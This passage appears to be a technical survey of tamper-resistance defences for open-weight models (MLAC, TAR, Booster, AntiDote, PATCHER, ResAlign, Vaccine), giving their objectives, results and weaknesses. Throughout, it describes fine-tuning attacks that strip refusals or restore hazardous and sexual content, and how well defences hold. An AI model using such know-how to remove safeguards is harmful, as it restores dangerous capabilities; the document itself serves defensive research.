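*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a defence called PATCHER, derives a bound on the shortcut's error. Suppose the real attack takes T steps, the simulated one takes K, and both use the same data and learning rate. For small learning rates, the error relative to the true gradient is at most about

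α · [M₋ · T + M₊ · G · (T − K)]

M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when K equals T. The first term is the error from ignoring the Hessian, and it grows with the length of the real attack regardless of the simulation's length. When the whole bound exceeds 1, it no longer guarantees that the update improves the model.

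### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, used meta-learning to make a published model hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task. They compared the attacker's position with an alternative that is always available, which is to start from random weights. With n training examples, the released model's value to the attacker is

Gain(n) = best harmful-task score from the released weights − best score from random weights

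"Best" means the attacker may try many settings in both cases. If the gain is zero or less, starting from the released model doesn't help the attacker.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model and adds a small output layer for the harmful task. An outer training loop adjusts the model's weights to make the attacker's loss as high as possible throughout the attack, while keeping the loss on a desired task low. The outer loop also strengthens the attacker by training the output layer and the attacker's learning rate to help the attack succeed.

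In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, the harmful task had only two possible answers, so a model could maximise its loss by always giving the wrong one. An attacker would then only have to swap the labels. The researchers therefore gave the simulated attacker a correction step that would undo swapped answers.

The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies in which they had replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The test attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps, while the simulated attacks had lasted only 16. Even so, the protected model was about as useful for identifying gender as a model with random weights. An older method that removes gender information without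 simulating any fine-tuning gave no protection.

The experiment showed that a defence could withstand attacks far longer than the simulated ones, but only for one narrow task on a tiny model. The developer also has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. The protected model could still learn to identify professions, but MLAC had trained on that task, so the result is only weak evidence that the model could still learn other harmless tasks.

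### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the idea to models thousands of times larger. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), can protect different kinds of safeguard. For hazardous biological knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it worked as follows:

1. Install an initial safeguard. The researchers trained the model so that its internal activations on hazardous text pointed towards fixed random vectors, while it continued to predict ordinary text normally.
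2. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of full fine-tuning. Six simulated attackers differed in their data and learning rates, and some trained on harmless text before turning to hazardous text.
3. Calculate a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, using hazardous text that the simulated attacker had not seen. The first-order shortcut carries the gradient back to the original weights.
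4. Calculate a retain loss on ordinary text, using the original weights. This loss rises if the model predicts the text less well or if its activations drift from those it had after the initial safeguard.
5. Update the original weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

The researchers repeated steps 2 to 5 for 750 outer steps. In symbols, TAR minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

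where E is the average over the simulated attackers. TAR therefore pursues worst-case protection indirectly. It minimises the average damage from a set of severe attacks, and nothing in the objective forces the model to withstand the most damaging one.

With 64 inner steps per outer step, the 750 outer steps require at least 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. A 64-step attack passes through the weights that a shorter attack would have reached, so Tamirisa and colleagues got more from each run by calculating the tamper-resistance loss at points along the way, for example every fourth step, and treating each point as a separate attack. Training used eight A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

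### Why TAR maximises entropy

An attacker who fine-tunes on hazardous text minimises cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. MLAC tried to make this loss as high as possible after the simulated attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the same on Llama, the model's loss rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack but was low at later steps, so the defence failed if the attacker kept training.

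This trick works partly because the outer loop averages the loss over the attack, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the loss is 200 at the first of sixteen checkpoints and 2 at the other fifteen, the average is 14.4, which counts as an excellent result in the outer loop even though the attack has succeeded. Maximising an unbounded loss can also wreck the model. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried it while developing the defence in *Booster*, and their model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt.

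TAR maximises entropy instead:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log(128,256), or about 11.76. The average across the simulated attack's checkpoints can approach this maximum only if the model assigns nearly equal probabilities at all of them. By the end of training, entropy was high throughout the simulated attack.

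The upper limit cannot be the full explanation, though, because Tamirisa and colleagues also capped the cross-entropy in their comparison, and the defence still failed at later steps. They support the use of entropy with experiments but do not prove that it must work better.

The effect lasted well beyond 64 steps. In one 1,000-step attack, the model's entropy stayed near its maximum for about the first 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. In an attack on a model protected by LLMU, an unlearning method that does not simulate attacks, the loss took fewer than 20 steps to fall to the level at which hazardous knowledge returns. Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, and models trained against longer ones resisted for longer.

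### Results on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of four-choice questions that test expert knowledge closely related to weapons. They ran 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack on the biosecurity model and 24 on the chemistry and cybersecurity models, mostly for 500 steps. They measured general accuracy with MMLU questions on subjects unrelated to the restricted topic. The table shows percentages, and guessing scores 25%.

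| Measure | Biosecurity | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy, undefended | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General accuracy, TAR before attacks | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
| Hazardous questions, undefended | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Hazardous questions, TAR before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| Hazardous questions, TAR after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Hazardous questions, LLMU after attacks | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |

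After the attacks, the biosecurity model averaged 35.2% on hazardous questions, about 10 points above guessing, compared with 45 for the undefended model. Attackers recovered most of the knowledge suppressed by LLMU, the best of the four other unlearning methods in the main comparison. A version of MLAC adapted to large language models scored 50.6% on hazardous questions after attacks, and its general accuracy was only 49.1% before them. Despite TAR's low average score, a few attacks with unfamiliar settings recovered most of its biological knowledge, and independent tests later found other weaknesses.

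The training substantially reduced general knowledge accuracy, from 67.3% to 54.7%, before anyone had attacked the model. The model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing shrank by 30%.

Much of this loss came from the initial safeguard, which on its own reduced general accuracy to 59.7%, accounting for 7.6 of the 12.6 points. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model with only the simulated attacks, its general accuracy was 62.5%, and after attacks it answered 35.5% of hazardous questions correctly, almost the same as with the full method. But it answered 47.3% of them correctly before any attack. The simulated attacks therefore protect against people who retrain the model, while protection against those who use it as released depends on the initial safeguard.

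A developer can also recover capability by giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised general accuracy by nearly 8 points, to 62.5%, and raised the score on hazardous questions after attacks by less than 5 points, to 39.9%. Many developers would accept that loss of protection for the gain in accuracy.

### Weaker results on refusals

For refusals, the developer wants the model to decline politely, so training it to guess at random would be pointless. Tamirisa and colleagues instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that falls as the model gives a preferred reply a higher probability relative to a rejected one. The simulated attackers trained a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful replies, and over 100 steps the outer loop adjusted the starting weights so that the attacked copy would still favour refusals.

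By the end of training, the copies subjected to simulated attacks preferred the refusal nearly every time. But in five test attacks using a different collection of 541 harmful exchanges, the protected model's attack success rate averaged 63.9%, only 8.6 points lower than ordinary Llama's 72.5%.

The protected model was also less safe before any attack. It answered 31.4% of harmful test requests, more than twice the 14.7% of ordinary Llama, and its score on a ten-point test of conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues say that safety before tampering was not their priority, but it matters to a developer minimising expected loss. If every copy is either attacked in this way or left unmodified, the protected model is expected to answer fewer harmful requests than ordinary Llama only when more than 66% of copies are attacked.

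### Costs for honest users

A tamper-resistant model might also resist legitimate fine-tuning. To check this, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two protected models on economics text. Accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% in the biosecurity model and from 58.6% to 62.8% in the chemistry model. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed, rising by 2 points in the first model and falling by 1 in the second.

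The test shows that a protected model can still learn an unrelated subject without losing its safeguard, but it covers only one subject and a low learning rate. No undefended model was fine-tuned on the same text, so we can't tell whether TAR slowed learning.

Users whose data overlap with the restricted topic face a worse problem. When the safeguard held against an attack, the attacked model's general accuracy was low too. The same can happen to an honest user whose data contain restricted material. That material was broad, and for biosecurity it included passages that a language model had labelled as cell biology. A student who fine-tunes the protected model on cell biology notes may therefore be training it much as the simulated attackers did, and could end up with a model that has low general accuracy.

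Zloczower and colleagues classify TAR as a defence meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, rather than one that deliberately makes the model collapse. The difference may not matter much to a user with overlapping data.

### Booster's single step

Booster reduces the simulated attack to one step. Huang and colleagues designed it for companies that host fine-tuning, where a customer's dataset may contain some harmful examples. Let f be the loss on refusals of harmful requests and h the loss on harmful answers. Booster minimises

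f(θ) + λ · [h(θ) − h(θ′)], where θ′ = θ − α · ∇h(θ) / ‖∇h(θ)‖

θ′ is the model after one harmful step of fixed length α. The bracket is the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss, so Booster tries to make the attacker's first step achieve little. MLAC and TAR look at how well the attack has done by the end. Booster looks at how fast it is progressing, which avoids the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw when they maximised the harmful loss itself.

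For a small step, the bracket is approximately α · ‖∇h(θ)‖, so Booster is close to a penalty on the steepness of the harmful loss at the released weights. This suggests a limitation, since a loss that is flat at those weights may be steep a short distance away.

With the first-order shortcut, the update is

θ ← θ − η · [∇f(θ) + λ · (∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′))]

Each update needs three gradients instead of one. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, alignment took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary refusal training.

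In the main tests of Booster, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews labelled by sentiment. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the attack success rate was 8.3% with Booster and 33.7% with ordinary refusal training, and accuracy on the reviews was about 93% in both cases. The protection weakened as the attack grew. With 20% harmful examples, the attack success rate was 25.5% with Booster and 61.7% with ordinary training. With 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, the rates were 50.9% and 75.3%. On a set of general instructions, Booster barely helped, with a rate of 36.7% against 40.7% for ordinary training. When all the data were harmless, Booster was slightly worse than ordinary training, at 1.9% against 1.3%.

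Booster is sensitive to the length of the simulated step. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the attack success rate from 8.3% to 72.4%, far above the rate with no defence. But Booster needs little harmful data, since 50 examples worked about as well as 5,000.

Other researchers have found Booster less effective under harsher conditions. In the PATCHER experiments, which used full fine-tuning on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against Booster and 56.0% against ordinary refusal training. Booster is also one of the six defences that weakened when Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer.

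### AntiDote's learned attacker

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) trains a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the attack directly instead of simulating fine-tuning. The hypernetwork takes the defended model's internal activations on a harmful prompt as input and outputs a pair of LoRA matrices. Adding the product of these matrices to the model's weights gives an attacked model in a single calculation.

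The two networks train alternately. The hypernetwork learns to produce matrices that make the model prefer a harmful reply to a safe one, and the defended model then learns to prefer the safe reply with those matrices in place. The hypernetwork's attacks improve as the model does, whereas TAR draws its attacks from a fixed set of procedures.

Sanyal and colleagues don't need the first-order shortcut, because they can calculate the exact gradient of the hypernetwork's output with respect to its inputs. But this gradient is exact only for the attacks the hypernetwork generates, and a real attacker fine-tunes the weights step by step. The method therefore works only to the extent that the generated matrices resemble the changes that fine-tuning makes.

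AntiDote also separates training for safety from training for usefulness. It removes the attack before calculating the loss on ordinary tasks, and it penalises the model for straying from the original model's predictions. Sanyal and colleagues attribute AntiDote's small loss of capability to this separation, but it is not new, since TAR also calculates its retain loss on unattacked weights.

AntiDote was tested on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. After safety training, each model was fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% harmless data. On the largest, Gemma-3-27B, the attack success rate was 9.8% with AntiDote and 44.2% with ordinary refusal training. The table gives the averages over all ten models.

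| Safety training | Attack success rate after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 38.6 |
| TAR | 29.0 |
| Booster | 9.6 |
| AntiDote | 7.4 |

AntiDote's lead over ordinary training is large, but its lead over Booster is about two points, and Booster did slightly better on one of the ten models. In a separate comparison on four standard benchmarks, AntiDote averaged 6.3% and Booster 7.3%, and Booster was ahead on school mathematics. Booster's results vary so much between research groups that differences of this size are weak evidence that training against a learned attacker works better than training against a single harmful step.

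Sanyal and colleagues also report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than its competitors against a set of 52 attacks and lost less than 0.5% on capability tests. Many of these attacks change only the prompt, so performance against them is weak evidence of resistance to adaptation. Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote against prompts that hide a harmful request among harmless instructions.

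### Longer attacks at a lower cost

Both TAR's experiments and the error bound suggest that longer simulations give better protection, but the obstacle is the compute they require. TAR runs a new attack for every outer step, while PATCHER runs a longer attack and uses it many times.

It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then makes 1,000 updates to the original, each of which lowers

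½ · loss(θ + δ) + ½ · loss(θ)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to remain safe after the recorded attack, and the second keeps it safe as released. After 1,000 updates, PATCHER simulates a new attack. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 steps of simulated fine-tuning for 15,000 updates, whereas TAR's schedule would need 64 simulated steps for each update.

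The recorded attack becomes outdated as the original weights change. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports an attack success rate of 8.8% when PATCHER replaced the attack every 200 updates, 11.0% at every 500 and 18.2% at every 1,000. Simulating an attack of 50 steps gave little protection and 300 steps gave much more, but the gains levelled off after that.

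PATCHER's 18.2% came from a test that fully fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Ordinary refusal training reached 56.0% in the same test. The attacker's harmful examples came from the same collection as the simulated attacker's. When they came from a second collection, the rates were 37.1% for PATCHER and 70.4% for ordinary training, and with a third they were 71.4% and 76.1%. PATCHER's advantage fell from 38 points to 5, although the method and length of the attack stayed the same.

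## Training against simulated ordinary customisation

A developer who wants to minimise expected loss can simulate ordinary projects instead of attacks. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that people often customise to draw a particular pet, face or artistic style. It reports that fine-tuning on harmless pictures brought back much of the sexual imagery that earlier unlearning methods had suppressed. Its method, ResAlign, trains the model against a range of plausible customisations.

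Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, trained by adding random noise to captioned pictures and teaching a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. A developer can therefore suppress a kind of picture by making the network bad at predicting the noise in it.

### A penalty for regained harm

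ResAlign measures harmfulness with a loss, L_harm(θ), equal to minus the squared error of the noise predictions on unsafe pictures. Lowering this loss makes the model worse at drawing them. A second loss, R(θ), keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original. Training minimises

L_harm(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)], where θ_FT = Adapt(θ, c)

The bracket is the harmfulness that the model regains during a simulated customisation c. Booster has a similar term, but it measures the effect of one step on harmful data, while ResAlign simulates a whole fine-tuning run. Collecting terms gives

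(1 − β) · L_harm(θ) + β · L_harm(θ_FT) + α · R(θ)

so β divides the effort between the released model and its customised copies. In one test, 18.1% of pictures were inappropriate after fine-tuning when β was 0.1, and between 6.1% and 9.6% were when β was between 0.3 and 0.9. At β = 1, where the released model's own harmfulness drops out of the objective, the figure was 24.1%. Training only for what happens after customisation therefore worked worse than training for both.

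### A gradient without the training path

As with TAR, calculating the exact gradient requires storing every step of the simulated run. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, one A100 processor had enough memory for only three steps.

ResAlign avoids this with an approximation. People who customise an image generator usually start from a capable model and change its weights only slightly. Li and colleagues therefore treat the fine-tuned weights as a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying near the start:

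θ_FT = the θ′ that minimises ℓ(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

Here ℓ is the loss on the customer's pictures, and a larger γ allows the weights to move further. The lowest value of this expression, considered as a function of θ, is called the Moreau envelope of ℓ, after the mathematician Jean-Jacques Moreau. At the minimum, the slope is zero:

∇ℓ(θ_FT) + (θ_FT − θ) / γ = 0

This equation contains only the first and last weights, so the steps between them no longer matter. Differentiating it shows how θ_FT shifts when θ does. Let g be the gradient of L_harm at the fine-tuned weights and M the Hessian of ℓ there. The gradient x that the developer needs is the solution of

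(I + γM) · x = g

ResAlign solves this by starting from x = 0 and repeatedly replacing x with g − γM · x. The first round gives x = g, which is the first-order shortcut used in TAR and Booster. Later rounds correct it for curvature, and each needs only the product of M with a vector.

Suppose the model has a single weight, γ is 1 and the curvature is 0.5. The correct x is then g / 1.5, or about 0.67g. Successive rounds give 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 times g, which approach the correct value. If the curvature is 2, the correct x is about 0.33g, but the rounds diverge, giving 1, −1, 3 and −5 times g. The procedure converges only if γ times the largest curvature is below 1. Li and colleagues set γ to 1 and found that larger values made the results less stable.

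The simulated runs are ordinary fine-tuning, with no penalty for moving away from the starting weights. ResAlign uses the envelope only afterwards, to calculate the gradient, so the envelope may describe those runs poorly. For a short run of plain gradient descent, the matching value of γ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. In ResAlign's simulations that is at most 0.003, far below the value of 1 that Li and colleagues used for every run. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step, has no such simple match.

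The better argument for the envelope is that it led to fewer inappropriate pictures after fine-tuning, about 7% of the test pictures compared with 16% for the first-order shortcut. Training took 58 minutes with the envelope and 50 with the shortcut.

### The simulated customisations

For each simulated run, ResAlign picks one option at random from each row of this table.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
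| Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.00001 or 0.000001 |
| Number of steps | 5, 10, 20 or 30 |
| Loss | Standard or prior-preserving |
| Weights trained | All of them, or LoRA |
| Optimiser | SGD or Adam |

The prior-preserving loss comes from DreamBooth, a popular way to teach a model one subject from a few photographs. While the model learns to draw somebody's dog, this loss also trains it on pictures of other dogs so that it doesn't start drawing every dog the same way. The table allows 96 combinations, but Li and colleagues excluded some, such as a high learning rate with many steps, because these made training unstable.

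The data vary too. The researchers sampled 100 prompts from a larger pool and generated a picture for each. Some of the pool came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts and pictures from Stable Diffusion's public Discord channels, and the rest came from two sets that contain unsafe prompts. ResAlign's simulated customers are therefore not all harmless, and some of its protection may come from the unsafe pictures used in the simulation.

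Simulating more customisations per update lowered the rate of inappropriate pictures after fine-tuning, with diminishing returns. The rate was 9.2% with one simulated customisation (44 minutes of training), 6.8% with three (58 minutes) and 5.4% with five (74 minutes).

Simulating a wider range of fine-tuning methods may also help. In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues added several more kinds of fine-tuning to the simulations and then adapted the model with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The rate fell from 6.9% to 4.8%.

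### Results after harmless fine-tuning

For the main test, Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned each model for 200 steps, more than six times as long as the longest simulated run. One dataset was 200 pictures of people and artistic styles from DreamBench++, whose publishers certify that it contains nothing harmful. The other was 100 pictures from DiffusionDB, none of which were in ResAlign's training data. The fine-tuned models generated pictures for 931 prompts that had tended to produce sexual images, though many did not contain a request for them, and an automatic detector checked the pictures. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate pictures, averaged over three runs.

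| Model | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

Stable Diffusion without unlearning scored 36.0%. AdvUnlearn, which trains against hostile prompts, looked much safer than ESD before fine-tuning but less safe after training on DiffusionDB. ResAlign also lost some protection, but far less than the others, and its rate stayed low for up to 500 steps.

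ResAlign's advantage was smaller on a second test with 200 other prompts and a different detector. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the rates were 5.5% for ResAlign, 8.2% for ESD and 12.3% for AdvUnlearn. On both tests, ResAlign did worse after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB than on the other dataset, even though part of its simulated data came from the same source as DiffusionDB. Knowing where customers' data will come from evidently doesn't prevent all the damage.

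ResAlign only slightly reduced ordinary image quality. FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), rose from 16.9 to 18.2. Pictures matched their captions almost as well as before. Training took about an hour on one A100 processor, compared with 14 minutes for ESD and three and a half hours for AdvUnlearn. Memory use peaked at about 56 gigabytes.

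The side effects appear when a prompt is unsafe or merely resembles an unsafe one. Because ResAlign makes noise prediction as bad as possible on unsafe pictures, the model may produce mosaics, streaks or distorted bodies for such prompts. Li and colleagues warn that some users may find these disturbing. They also tried two gentler losses, which steer the model towards a safe picture instead. With ESD's loss, 6.1% of pictures were inappropriate before fine-tuning, rising to 8.2% and 11.8% after LoRA training on the two datasets. With the other loss, the figures were 12.3%, 16.1% and 16.7%. The gentler versions still lost little safety during fine-tuning, but they were less safe to begin with.

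### Unfamiliar methods and harmful pictures

A forecast will miss some methods, so it matters how well ResAlign works on methods it did not simulate. The next test included two of these, Custom Diffusion and SVDiff. After Custom Diffusion training on paintings, 0.1% of pictures were inappropriate, and after SVDiff training on faces, 0.5% were, compared with 0.2% for DreamBooth and 0.3% for LoRA. Without unlearning, the figures for the same four projects were between 32% and 37%. The customised pictures resembled their subjects about as closely as those from ordinary Stable Diffusion. However, the test did not include any other unlearning method, so we can't tell from it how much of the protection came from the simulations.

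ResAlign also stayed safer than the other methods when Li and colleagues mixed sexually explicit pictures into the training data. Once these made up 20% of the data or more, most of the other models were nearly as unsafe as Stable Diffusion without unlearning. ResAlign's rate of unsafe images rose too, but stayed well below theirs. It reached about 24% when all the pictures were explicit and the attacker also used a training term that pushed the weights away from the released ones, though the extra term made little difference. The method therefore slows someone who wants to restore sexual imagery but does not stop them, and Li and colleagues doubt that any method can.

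A rival group, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), has since tested ResAlign in *Erased but Recoverable*. They taught protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw a particular dog, using four photographs. ResAlign's failure rate on nudity was 12% before fine-tuning and between 12% and 14% after DreamBooth, LoRA or Custom Diffusion. The starting rate is much higher than in the original study, perhaps because the prompts differed and the detector counted bare feet and armpits as failures. But the small change after fine-tuning supports the original finding. Under the same conditions, the failure rate of another method, Co-Erasing, rose from 2% to between 17% and 30%.

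The results for guns were worse. ResAlign's failure rate was 4% before fine-tuning, 4% to 8% after the three familiar methods, and 14% after BOFT and 12% after LoHa, which use different kinds of matrix to change the weights. Prompts optimised to get around the safeguard succeeded 36% of the time before fine-tuning and 56% after DreamBooth. ResAlign may have done worse partly because its designers had not tuned it for guns.

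Li, Xiong and colleagues argue that ResAlign may struggle with unfamiliar adaptations because it relies on representative ones. Their own method, SHACE, did better with BOFT and LoHa, at 4% each, but it also relies on a forecast. Before unlearning, it fine-tunes the original model with DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion to find the attention heads (components of the network) whose output changes least, and then avoids editing them. Its success suggests that developers can use simulated customisations to decide which weights to edit, as well as training the model against them.

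### Replacing the hand-made list with usage records

Because ResAlign picks its settings at random from a hand-made list, a setting that almost nobody uses can count as much as the most popular one. A developer with an adaptation distribution p(k) could instead minimise

(1 − β) · L_harm(θ) + β · Σ p(k) · L_harm(Adapt(θ, c_k)) + α · R(θ)

This means drawing each simulated customisation according to its estimated probability, or according to q(k) if some failures would do more harm than others. The learning rate, the number of steps and the method should all come from the same record, because drawing them separately would create combinations that nobody uses. For example, customers who choose a high learning rate may train for less time. The training data can be artificial examples written from a summary of each type. The share u reserved for unseen types can go to unusual methods and settings.

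With three simulations per update, a type with a probability of 1% appears only about once in 33 updates. The developer can draw such a rare type more often, with probability s(k), and multiply its gradient by p(k)/s(k). A 1% type drawn 10% of the time would get a weight of 0.1. This keeps the average objective the same, and training no longer depends on a handful of draws of the rare type.

One of ResAlign's experiments suggests when better records would change the training. Li and colleagues trained one model against simulated LoRA only and another against both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The first two columns of figures below show the percentage of inappropriate pictures in their tests. The last two combine these results with the two invented forecasts from the earlier example, in which full fine-tuning made up 5% or 20% of adaptations.

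| Simulated in training | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | Expected, 5% full | Expected, 20% full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 9.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Both | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Specialising in LoRA is better only if full fine-tuning makes up less than about 8% of adaptations, so the two forecasts, 5% and 20%, favour different training. Compared with the better choice, simulating both methods when the share is 5% raises the expected rate by 0.2 points, while simulating only LoRA when it is 20% raises it by 0.8 points. A developer who can't tell which forecast is right should therefore simulate both. The LoRA results are also close enough that the apparent benefit of specialising could be due to chance.

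Li and colleagues suggest a modest form of tailoring, in which a developer whose users mostly make avatars would simulate more training on faces, with lower learning rates. They expect this to work better but report no test of it. They already use some real usage data, from DiffusionDB. However, DiffusionDB records what people asked an image generator to draw, so, like chat telemetry, it is little help in predicting what they would use for fine-tuning. Better records of training data would probably be more useful than better records of settings, since varying the simulated data accounted for much more of ResAlign's improvement.

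### What may not carry over to language models

ResAlign's objective would be easy to write for a language model, though whether it would work as well is much less certain. L_harm could measure the probability the model assigns to harmful answers, R could keep its ordinary answers close to the original model's, and the simulated customers could train on invoices or code.

The main experiments covered only sexual imagery, which the model can avoid by producing a spoiled picture. A language model has to refuse in clear sentences, and it must still discuss medicine with a nurse while declining to help a poisoner. The gentler losses, which train the model to produce a safe picture instead of a ruined one, are the closest equivalent to refusal, and they left the model less safe before and after fine-tuning. TAR showed a similar pattern, since it was much better at keeping hazardous knowledge suppressed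 than at preserving refusals.

Scaling to larger models is another obstacle. The main network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has under a billion weights. Li and colleagues also protected four other image models, including the larger SDXL, and between 3.1% and 8.7% of their pictures were inappropriate after LoRA fine-tuning. All of these models are small compared with current language models, and simulation takes more compute as models grow. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 7,442 minutes of training, more than five days, for TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ResAlign's simulations are shorter, so it should take less time than TAR, but still far more than an hour on a model of that size.

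The simulated runs would also need to match how people train language models. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning on 5,000 examples took about 1,250 updates, more than forty times as many as ResAlign's longest simulation. Continued pretraining can take far longer and move the weights further, which makes it harder to defend the assumption that they stay near their starting values. Short simulations would still catch some of the damage, since 25 updates were enough to break refusals in Guo and colleagues' study, but only if they included learning rates as high as those that caused it.

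Experiments on unlearning in language models give another reason for caution. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tests whether unlearning survives 200 steps of full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, with eight examples per step. ResAlign's main test used the same number of steps and the same learning rate, but only one example per step. None of the unlearning methods withstood training on documents related to the hazardous subject. For the older methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to return scores on hazardous biology questions to their original level.

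It is also unclear whether a language model needs such varied simulations. Wang and colleagues did not simulate any fine-tuning. Instead, they added a penalty to unlearning that applies when the model is easy to improve on a harmless dataset. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, which they then fine-tuned on six ordinary tasks. With an existing unlearning method alone, the model answered an average of 58% of hazardous questions correctly during this fine-tuning, compared with 63% for the model without unlearning. Adding the penalty reduced the average to 35% with one dataset, school mathematics, and to 36% with three. In ResAlign, by contrast, more varied data helped a great deal.

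Wang and colleagues suggest that several datasets may pull the training in conflicting directions. The two methods differ too much for this comparison to show whether varied datasets help language models in general. But a developer should test on a small model whether several simulated datasets work better than one before paying for a detailed forecast of what customers will do.

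## Building robustness without a forecast

Simulating attackers or customers takes a lot of compute, and the simulation may not match what people later do. A developer can instead aim for generic robustness, which is resistance to weight changes that doesn't depend on predicting them. Some methods disturb the model during safety training, some extend refusal behavior past the first words of an answer, and some keep hazardous material out of the training data.

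### Training under disturbance

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the new weights change the numbers that pass between its layers, and those numbers change its answers. A developer can imitate this damage without any fine-tuning by adding a disturbance, δ, to the weights or to the numbers between layers. Perturbation methods do this during safety training, and they share one objective:

min over θ of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_safe(θ, δ) + λ · L_retain(θ) }

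L_safe is high when the disturbed model behaves unsafely, L_retain measures how badly the model does on ordinary text, and λ sets the balance between them. The inner maximum is the damage from the worst disturbance of length ρ or less. Training adjusts θ until even that disturbance does little harm. The formula resembles the worst-case objective Max(θ, B), but it limits the size of the disturbance instead of the attacker's budget. It contains no customer dataset, learning rate or number of steps.

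Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Over a short distance, however, a loss rises fastest along its gradient g, so the worst disturbance is roughly

δ = ρ · g / ‖g‖

If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with ρ = 0.1 the disturbance is (0.06, 0.08).

### Disturbing embeddings

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) applies the disturbance to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. The researchers ran the same safety examples through Llama-2-7B before and after fine-tuning and measured how far each attention layer's output had moved. Both this drift and the harmfulness of the model's answers grew with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The researchers infer that drift breaks the safeguard because the shifted embeddings no longer carry the right information about the request. Their evidence is a correlation,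 which doesn't prove that the drift causes the harmful answers.

The link between weights and embeddings is simple. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning adds ΔW, the output changes from Wx to Wx + ΔW·x. The developer doesn't know ΔW, but can train the model to tolerate an added term of limited size. For each batch of harmful requests and refusals, Vaccine makes two passes:

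1. It calculates how the loss depends on the embeddings in every layer and uses this gradient to find the worst disturbance. The limit ρ applies to all layers together.
2. It adds the disturbance, runs the batch again and updates the weights to make the refusals more likely.

The second pass roughly doubles the compute. Memory is a bigger problem because the method has to store a disturbance for every layer. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) reduces memory use by disturbing only selected layers.

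According to Huang and colleagues, Vaccine lowered harmfulness by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training when customers' data included harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone did little damage to safety in their experiments, so the results can't show how well Vaccine prevents such damage.

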